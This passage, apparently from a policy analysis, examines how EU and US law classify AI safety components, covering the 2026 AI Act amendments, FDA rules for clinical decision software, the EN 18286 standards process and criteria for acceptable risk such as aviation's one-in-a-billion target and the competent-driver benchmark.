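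According to the Commission's draft, evidence that a system has a safety function ($S$) comes from the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent injury. Evidence that a system's failure would be dangerous ($F$) comes from its architecture and an analysis of its failures, which include missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of accuracy. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and inconvenience or purely financial loss does not count. Lane assistance can be a safety component even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision.

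The "must" in $T$ is open to interpretation because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards written at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. Jacobs and colleagues argue that Article 6(1) still covers these products, although a literal reading would exclude them because outside assessment is optional. They point out that Article 43(3) sets conditions for manufacturers of high-risk systems who use this option, and those conditions would have no purpose if such systems were never high-risk. The Commission's draft takes the same view, so a system can be high-risk even if no outside body ever examines it.

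### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended these rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Both presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not match the regulation's own record.

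The amended definition of a safety component keeps both $S$ and $F$. It now also spells out $S$: a component has a safety function if its provider means it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Article 6 also gained three paragraphs:

- Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
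- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, despite Article 6(1a).
- Article 6(1c) concerns products that need outside assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference. These products no longer satisfy $T$.

Article 6(1c) removes some unnecessary assessments, but it can also exempt a dangerous system. For example, a wireless door lock might need outside assessment only for its use of the radio spectrum. If a fault in the lock's AI could trap a family in a fire, the AI is a safety component, but it is not classed as high-risk.

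The regulation also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained vehicles and aircraft. Article 6(1) still determines whether the AI in a Section B product is high-risk, but the sector's own law has to set the requirements. The Commission must therefore add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the ones written for the AI Act.

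Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, because standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. A voluntary standard is indeed a weak substitute for a legal duty, but the high-risk rules for AI in other Annex I products do not apply until 2 August 2028 either. Workers who use machinery will be worse off only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements, and the regulation requires the Commission to ensure a consistent level of protection.

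For the uses in Annex III, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union cited late standards as one reason for postponing both dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers identical copies sold later, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy of its ward software by August 2028 can keep selling that version without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most learned systems eventually need retraining, so how long other providers can use the exemption will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

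### Whether a provider can describe its way out

Recital 7, in the amending regulation's explanatory preamble, lets the provider determine a system's purpose. If purpose were the only test, a provider could avoid assessment by describing a dangerous component as an efficiency tool. Article 6(1b) is meant to prevent this. Where the two conflict, the article prevails, because a recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it. The conflict is also narrower than it first appears, since recital 7 discusses purpose only to explain what a safety function is.

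Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. This applies even if the provider states that the software is meant to save energy and so has no safety function, in which case Article 6(1a) alone would seem to exclude it as performance optimisation. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is excluded, because its failure leads to a cold house or a higher bill.

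Whether the AI must be assessed also depends on the rest of the appliance. If a separate mechanical device cuts off the gas whenever combustion goes wrong, a failure of the AI may no longer endanger anyone. This gives providers a good reason to add independent safeguards. When a provider argues that a safeguard removes the danger, the assessor or authority should check that the safeguard works when the AI has failed, and that the same fault cannot disable both.

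Assistance systems are harder to classify. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI should brake when it detects an imminent collision. When a worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI does not recognise a person and the forklift does not brake. They fear that narrowing the definition further would exclude such systems. Under the present text, emergency braking qualifies because of its purpose. But a provider could sell it as "driver assistance" and argue that a failure merely leaves the driver to brake, as drivers always have.

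Whether a failure endangers people depends on what it is compared with. The Commission's draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard but does not specify the baseline. An automatic brake that fails to engage adds no hazard compared with an ordinary forklift, but a great deal compared with a forklift whose automatic brake works. The second comparison is better because drivers who trust the brake will probably watch less carefully, as will nurses who rely on ward software. A provider that claims its assistance system is harmless when it fails should have to show how users behave after months of relying on it.

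The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An irrigation optimiser that could flood a greenhouse and destroy the crop, without hurting anyone, therefore seems to fall under the exclusion in Article 6(1a), with no provision to reverse it.

Providers also make the first classification, under the supervision of national authorities. If a provider wrongly decides that its system is not high-risk, no assessor will examine the system unless an authority happens to check it. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring any provider that relies on Article 6(1a) to keep a written failure analysis and hand it over on request.

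### Dangerous systems that the EU rule misses

Jacobs and colleagues attribute the largest gaps to $T$, the requirement that the product already needs outside assessment. Most of the product laws in Annex I predate the AI Act, and the lawmakers who wrote them decided which products needed an outside assessor without considering AI. Adding AI can make a product much more dangerous without moving it into a stricter category.

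Suppose a manufacturer of floor-cleaning machines replaces the person who walks behind each machine with software that steers it and detects people in its way. If the machine needed no outside assessment before, it may still need none. In that case, the software is not high-risk, even though it is a safety component.

The Machinery Regulation partly closes this gap by requiring outside assessment for machinery and components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Jacobs and colleagues note that medical-device law has similar arrangements, but that most of the other product laws do not. Even for machinery, the provision may not cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training, although such a network can still fail to detect a person.

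Custom-made medical devices are another gap. EU law requires outside assessment for most devices in the higher risk classes, but exempts custom-made ones unless they are implants in class III, the highest class. Since $T$ is false for the exempt devices, their AI is subject to neither outside assessment nor the Act's substantive requirements. Jacobs and colleagues think this is probably unintended and want it corrected urgently, but the 2026 amendments to Article 6 did not do so.

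A custom-made device is made to a written prescription for a single patient, and an adapted mass-produced device does not qualify as custom-made. The number of patients affected may therefore be small, but a provider could build the same trained model into hundreds of custom devices, exposing every patient who uses one to any fault in the model.

The EU relied on existing product categories to avoid assessing the same product twice and to keep low-risk products out. A legislature could keep that benefit and close both gaps by adding two alternatives to $T$. A system would then satisfy the condition if its product needs outside assessment, if the product belongs to a high-risk class but has an exemption, or if the AI creates a serious hazard that the product's category does not reflect. Small workshops that make devices for individual patients would bear part of the added cost, so the requirements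 for them would have to be short.

### The US boundary for medical software

US law on medical software depends much more on whether a professional can check the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
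- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains in guidance how it applies these conditions. The 2022 version listed software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency loosened the guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

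The exemption is largely a test of autonomy. It spares reference tools that a doctor can easily check, and it gives providers a reason to show how their software reaches a recommendation. But a busy doctor may accept a recommendation without reading the basis for it. For a learned model, that basis may also be little more than a list of inputs, because nobody can read the model's reasoning from its weights. The exemption is therefore safest when the FDA considers whether doctors actually check the advice in the time they have.

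### Five systems under both regimes

The table applies the EU rules as they will stand once the high-risk provisions take effect.

| System | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | High-risk, with requirements set by vehicle law | No federal approval before sale |
| Deterioration alert for hospital wards | High-risk | Medical device |
| AI safety stop on a hand-fed metal press | High-risk, with requirements set by machinery law | No federal approval before sale |
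| AI in a custom-made dosing device | Not high-risk | Medical device, with a narrow exemption from premarket approval |
| General chatbot asked about chest pain | Depends on how the provider presents it | Probably not a medical device |

The taxi's driving software is a component whose failure can kill, and EU law requires an authority to approve the type of vehicle, so the software satisfies both $F$ and $T$. Because vehicles are in Section B, the detailed AI requirements have to be set through vehicle law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. States can add controls; California, for example, requires a permit to run driverless cars on public roads.

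The deterioration alert is itself a medical device, so it satisfies $P$ whether or not it is a safety component. EU device law puts software in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. Even one class lower, the alert would need outside assessment. In the United States, the alert probably fails the test of independent review, because a nurse who has minutes to act cannot work through the basis for the score. It may also analyse signals from bedside monitors, which would rule out the exemption. A different product from the same provider might qualify for the exemption, such as a daily list of patients to discuss on the ward round, with the laboratory results behind each entry.

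The press's safety stop is meant to prevent injury, so it satisfies $S$. If the stop keeps learning in use, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment. If its weights are fixed, whether it satisfies $T$ depends on the machine. The regulation lists hand-fed presses for cold metalworking among the machines that need outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, and on the Commission's reading this is enough for $T$. The same stop in an unlisted machine might not satisfy $T$. In the United States, federal workplace rules require the employer to guard the press, but no federal agency approves an ordinary press before sale.

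A program written to one patient's prescription to calculate doses of a dangerous drug is an example of a custom-made device. A wrong dose could kill, so the program belongs in class III. Because it is not an implant, EU law does not require outside assessment and does not classify the AI as high-risk. US law also exempts custom devices from premarket approval, but only up to five units a year of a given type, so a provider could not use the exemption for hundreds of devices with the same model.

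The chatbot is the least certain case. Its provider has not designed it as a medical device, but it can answer someone who describes chest pain, and a wrongly reassuring answer could delay an ambulance. Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A chatbot advertised as a helper for any health question could therefore fall under medical-device law or the Annex III entry on emergency triage. If the provider consistently excludes such uses, the chatbot would probably fall under neither, though models with no fixed purpose raise further problems.

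In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends on whether its provider intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot without medical claims therefore probably stays outside FDA review. If the provider does intend the chatbot for those uses, the decision-support exemption does not help, because it covers only advice to health professionals. Under either regime, two chatbots could give a patient the same dangerous answer and be classified differently because their providers described them differently.

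A system's classification can also change after release. For example, a hospital in the EU that sets up a general chatbot to triage patients changes the chatbot's intended purpose. If that makes the system high-risk, the hospital takes on the provider's legal duties, including the conformity assessment.

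## Who writes the standard, and what kind of standard to write

Once a law settles which systems need assessment, someone has to write the requirements that assessors will apply. In the European Union, private standards organisations write most of these requirements. The EU has relied on these organisations since 1985, when it began to limit product laws to "essential requirements".

### From request to legal effect

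EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, is the first standard the European standards organisations have completed for the AI Act. It stems from a May 2023 request in which the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission amended it in June 2025, after the Act had become law.

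JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, who advise on the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so an assessor can fail a provider for ignoring a requirement but not a recommendation.

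When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces part of EN 18286, dates that standard's enquiry draft to October 2025. CEN and CENELEC members then hold a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 for EN 18286.

The European Commission reviews the finished standard before giving it legal effect. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described the checklist it uses. The text must be consistent with the law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. The Commission can hire outside consultants for such reviews, but for AI it has decided to use its own staff. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal,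 and a provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, which an annex lists clause by clause. EN 18286 covers the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Even if the standard were cited, a provider that followed it for its ward software would gain no presumption that the software is accurate.

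Under one item on the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. But the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission can hardly apply this item strictly, because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. Still, the mismatch is a sign that the EU built its review for standards about products, such as toys and lifts, whose properties a laboratory can measure.

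### The record so far

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

Although adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023, unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differed from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that a provider meets the Act's quality-management requirement.

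CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations announced in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in the enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. So even if someone points out a missing hazard during the enquiry, the first version that providers use may still omit it.

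Most of the requested standards are unfinished. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets and conformity assessment as still in development. The European Parliament reported on 21 October that only EN 18286 had been published.

Sources give different dates for the publication of EN 18286. The Parliament puts it in October 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists adoption on 12 July and entry into force on 14 October, which may explain the difference.

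For a provider, the date of citation in the Official Journal matters more, and there is no clear evidence that the Commission has cited EN 18286. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, a 23 July 2026 announcement by the UK standards body BSI, describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity". However, CEN's catalogue entry, which predates publication, marked it "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. The Parliament calls it a harmonised standard but does not mention a citation. "Harmonised" means only that the Commission requested the standard, so a harmonised standard may still give no presumption. An assessor should look for the reference in the Official Journal before accepting a provider's claim to the presumption.

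### If the standards are late or inadequate

Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard. They can prove by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 41, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications. A provider that follows them is presumed to conform, as with a cited standard. A provider that does not must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so departing from common specifications is harder than departing from a standard.

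The missed deadlines probably gave the Commission grounds to use this power, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21, arguing that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help providers understand the law but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

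The EU instead postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. This gave providers more time but delayed protection for the people at risk. A legislature could avoid such a delay by requiring in advance that the authority publish temporary specifications if no standard has legal effect a year before the rules apply. The specifications would lapse once a standard takes legal effect. The authority would need enough technical staff to write them. The Commission used about a dozen officials just to review the drafts in February 2025, and writing requirements for ten areas would take far more.

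### Requirements for the process or for the outcome

EN 18286 is a process standard. The October 2025 draft covers management responsibility, staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. A hospital software company could combine it with ISO 13485, the quality-management standard that medical device makers commonly follow.

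Process standards are useful because some hazards have no agreed test. No laboratory can measure in advance how well a taxi company will investigate a near miss, but an auditor can check whether someone is responsible for investigating it and has the authority to take cars off the road. JTC 21 can also agree that providers must document their training data long before experts agree on how to measure its quality. But good records are easier to produce than safe software, and a company can hold every required meeting and file every required report while its engineers ignore the results.

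An outcome standard leaves the method to the provider, but it has to measure the right result. Suppose a standard lets ward software miss at most 8% of the patients who deteriorate, and an assessor tests two products on the records of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorated:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients detected | 45 | 47 |
| Missed | 10% | 6% |
| False alarms | 90 | 893 |
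| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 |

Product B passes and product A fails, but B raises so many false alarms that it might leave patients worse off than A would. The standard therefore needs to limit false alarms as well as misses.

The standard also needs to specify the patient population used for testing. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, product A would detect 9 of them and raise about 94 false alarms. Only about one alert in eleven would be real, making the same software much less useful there. A provider could choose a test population that makes its product look better, unless the standard fixes the population or requires results for several.

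Getting two laboratories to obtain the same result is also difficult. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI should require measured properties, such as the miss rate, to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs on every run. The laboratory would first measure the system with its random seeds and software versions fixed, then vary the conditions to resemble real use and report how much the result changes. The provider would supply a software environment in which outsiders can rerun the test, and state which functions nobody has tested yet.

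Even a well-designed test can lose its value if the test records are public, because a provider can train the software on them or adjust it until it passes. The software may then do worse on new patients. The standard can publish the method and the pass mark while the assessor keeps the records secret.

Outcome standards work best when failures are common enough to count and experts agree on the right answer. Missed deteriorations on a ward meet both conditions fairly well, although doctors may disagree about when a patient began to deteriorate. Fatal taxi crashes are too rare to count before release, so assessors have to rely more on process requirements and on outcomes they can measure, such as how reliably the software detects pedestrians in different lighting.

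### Existing safety standards

Engineers in the car, medical and aviation industries already work to safety standards, some of which predate the widespread use of machine learning:

| Standard | Applies to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | Analyse the hazards that faults could cause, grade them, and develop and test more strictly for the higher grades |
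| ISO 21448 | Functions of road vehicles that depend on sensing the surroundings | Find and reduce situations that are dangerous even though nothing has broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the AI, control its data, and argue from evidence that it meets them |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | Build a safety case for the whole product |
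| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Follow set steps for development and maintenance, with more of them where a failure could do more harm |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Meet a list of objectives that grows with the severity of a failure, including tracing between requirements and code |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Follow a process for developing and approving learned components (still a draft in 2025) |

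A driverless taxi company would need several of these standards. ISO 26262 covers a steering motor that fails. ISO 21448 covers a camera that works as designed but cannot distinguish a pale coat from a pale wall. ISO/PAS 8800 covers a training set with too few people in pale coats.

Most of these requirements concern process. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but not for design errors in software, which does not wear out like hardware. None of the standards in the table sets a maximum rate at which a trained network may miss pedestrians or patients. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 call for developers to set and justify their own criteria, which lets the standards cover many products but leaves assessors without a common pass mark.

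Aviation has the most visible gap, because DO-178C relies on tracing that does not work for learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, have been jointly developing ARP6983/ED-324 to fill it. Anyone seeking approval for a learned component should check whether they have since issued a final version.

### General rules for evidence, sector rules for pass marks

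JTC 21 writes mainly general standards, which apply to AI in every sector. A general standard saves work, since a provider that sells to hospitals and railways can use the same system for documents and logs. But it cannot include a pass mark that makes sense for both. Sector standards can, though each industry may then invent its own way to measure the same thing.

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. The general standards would specify the provider's duties, the types of test and the format of the evidence. A shorter document for each field of use, which they call a profile, would add the operating conditions and the pass marks. For clinical software that helps to prioritise patients, the general standard might define how to test whether the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The clinical profile would require that match for each demographic group.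 It would also set the lowest acceptable rates of correct alerts and correct non-alerts, and the share of sick patients in the test population. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

The proposal would make assessment more consistent. A provider would assemble one file, with an index linking each legal requirement to a test report or a record of the process. Laboratories could use the same tools in several industries. When experts found a better test, JTC 21 could update the general standard without rewriting every profile.

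The main problem is that the profiles come last. JTC 21's drafts include an evaluation method for computer vision, but the main ones are general standards, and those are already late. If the Commission cites the general standards first, providers of ward software could gain a presumption of conformity before anyone has set a pass mark for that software. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating, when it cites a general standard, that the presumption does not cover the level of performance.

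Bisconti and Galisai also warn that checks could be missed when two authorities share responsibility. A medical regulator may assume the AI authority has checked the training data, while the AI authority assumes the medical regulator has. They recommend that the authorities train together and cooperate. A legislature could go further and make one authority responsible for the complete file, with a duty to consult the other.

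For safety-critical systems, the profiles should come first where the sector already knows enough to write them. Hospitals have long records of deteriorating patients and experience with simpler warning scores, so a committee of doctors and statisticians could draft pass marks for ward software now and adopt JTC 21's format later. In newer fields, a general process standard may be the best available for some years.

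### Private committees and public decisions

Some technical choices in a standard are also choices about who bears a risk. Suppose a standard for ward software limits only the average miss rate. A product could meet it while missing patients in a small ethnic group at twice the rate of other patients on the ward. If the standard sets the limit for each group separately, that product could fail, but providers would have to collect more data and some may leave the market. Statisticians can calculate how much data each option needs, but deciding which option is fair is outside their expertise.

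Critics object to private committees making such choices. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) wrote that standards organisations seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted JTC 21's experts to disclose their employers, consultants to name their clients, and the committee to publish its minutes and working documents.

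The evidence on who sits in JTC 21 is poor. Euronews (2025) reported the campaign group's count of 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24) and 9% represented civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independent, or if industry experts answered the questionnaire less often. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the Commission has no official statistics, the committee's membership list does not show employers, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, apart from what is in the official minutes.

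Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because large companies can pay experts to attend for years and most other groups cannot. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, and these sums cover every field of standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back. Even so, the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286.

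The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical knowledge that providers have, and that providers are the main users of the resulting standards. Members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but the Commission rejects that rule here because it would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason not to ban industry experts, but it does little to justify keeping their employers secret, since an engineer can disclose an employer and still take part.

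JTC 21's record gives little support to another claim by defenders of private standards, that industry committees work faster than legislatures. JTC 21 fell behind, and in trying to catch up, it gave the latest drafts to a smaller group.

The Commission's review is a better safeguard. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and criticised the drafts in 2025, so it does not simply approve what it receives. But it says that if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law, it may not interfere with the technical content. Where the law asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, several very different standards could match it, and the committee would in effect choose between them.

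The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to her office's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. Because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards are good.

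A reasonable reform would be to keep industry experts on the committee and publish each member's employer, paying clients and votes. The committee could also publish a short explanation of each choice that shifts risk from one group to another, along with the main objections to it. Public authorities could then make the most contested choices themselves, especially what level of risk is acceptable.

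### Access to the text

Standards organisations earn money by selling standards, so people often have to pay to read the rules that protect them. The EU Court of Justice limited this practice on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for several harmonised standards. The Court held that the standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

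The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling gives the public no right to drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The first point follows from the Court's reasoning, which rests on legal effects, but the second is less certain. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

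The narrow reading is awkward for safety because people outside the committee gain a right to read a standard only after the Commission has approved it, when it is harder to correct than it was as a draft. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by letting anyone comment through a national standards body. For drafts on the accelerated schedule, however, those comments may affect only the second version.

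Access can also be slow. A letter from the European Commission (2025) concerns an applicant who asked for a list of standards in May 2024, less than three months after the ruling, and had to apply again that November. A patients' group that needs to check the standard behind a hospital's software should not have to wait that long. The Commission could publish each standard in full on the day it cites it, and compensate the standards organisations for lost sales.

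## Setting the acceptable level of risk

An assessor can measure how often ward software misses a deteriorating patient, but can pass or fail the software only after someone decides how many missed patients are acceptable. More data can inform that decision but cannot settle it, because the decision weighs harm to some people against benefits and costs to others. *Bounding the Black Box*, in which Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose a way to certify AI systems, compares the decision to setting a speed limit. A lower limit would save lives, but society accepts some deaths in return for faster travel.

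Authorities can choose from several criteria. In the table, $r$ is the rate at which the system causes death or some other specified harm.

| Criterion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Absolute rate | $r \le$ a fixed number |
| No worse than the present system | $r \le r_{\text{present}}$ |
| Better than the average human | $r < r_{\text{average}}$ |
| As good as a competent and careful human | $r \le r_{\text{careful}}$ |
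| As low as reasonably practicable | Add every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents |
| Medical benefit against risk | Expected benefit to patients > expected harm to patients |

### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known absolute rate comes from aviation. A failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft may have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, explains how the authorities arrived at it:

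- In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours worldwide.
- If aircraft systems caused 10% of them, that made four per ten million hours.
- New aircraft were supposed to be safer, so the target for all systems together became less than one accident per ten million hours.
- A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition received a hundredth of the total:

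$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The figure is therefore a limit for each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. The figure was originally set by comparison with aircraft already flying, although it looks absolute. It depends on two assumed round numbers, the 10% and the 100, and on a choice about how much safer new aircraft should be.

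Less severe failures may happen more often. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists the probability bands, and aviation guidance matches each band to a class of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
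| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Meeting a numerical risk target is not enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes its methods as a supplement to engineering judgement, and the underlying regulation also has a "no-single-failure requirement". Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, designers had to assume that any single component could fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. An authority could do the same for AI hazards whose probability nobody can estimate.

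### Comparing the system with what it replaces

A comparative criterion bases its limit on the risk of whatever the system will replace. For ward software, that is the nurses' regular observations and any simple warning score the hospital already uses. The authority must specify whether it is comparing rates or totals. If driverless taxis caused 20% fewer deaths per mile but were so cheap that people travelled 50% more miles, total deaths would rise by 20%.

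The average human driver is a low benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A car could beat it and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Vehicle regulators have therefore chosen a higher benchmark. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving, which require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

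The rules exist in two versions, and the binding one, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. However, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

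The UN rules set no numerical threshold for the criterion. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found general requirements, such as that the car's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative ones. According to a summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They may model a reference driver, compare the car's behaviour with good driving, or combine the two. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different reference drivers, and the authority would have to judge each one's benchmark as well as its evidence. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

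National authorities can make the criterion more concrete. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, reports that the Netherlands is considering defining a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British law requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In an earlier consultation by Britain's law reform bodies, all respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

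The British government considered but rejected a numerical target for self-driving cars, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials would be too small to show whether a car met the target, risk differs between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

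Behaviour is easier to examine than death rates, but it is weaker evidence about software than about people. An examiner can infer a lot from an hour with a human driver, because someone who notices one pedestrian will usually notice the next. That inference is not reliable for learned software, so a behavioural standard still needs a limit on rare failures.

### Weighing harm against cost and benefit

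British workplace safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a precaution costs $c$ and prevents $d$ expected deaths, and the authority values preventing one death at $v$, the provider must adopt it when

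$$c \le g \times d \times v$$

where $g$ is a factor greater than one. Suppose an extra sensor would cost a taxi fleet \$4 million and prevent 0.3 deaths, and the authority sets $v$ at \$10 million. The benefit is worth \$3 million, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the sensor. With $g = 3$, the company must fit it, because \$4 million is less than \$9 million.
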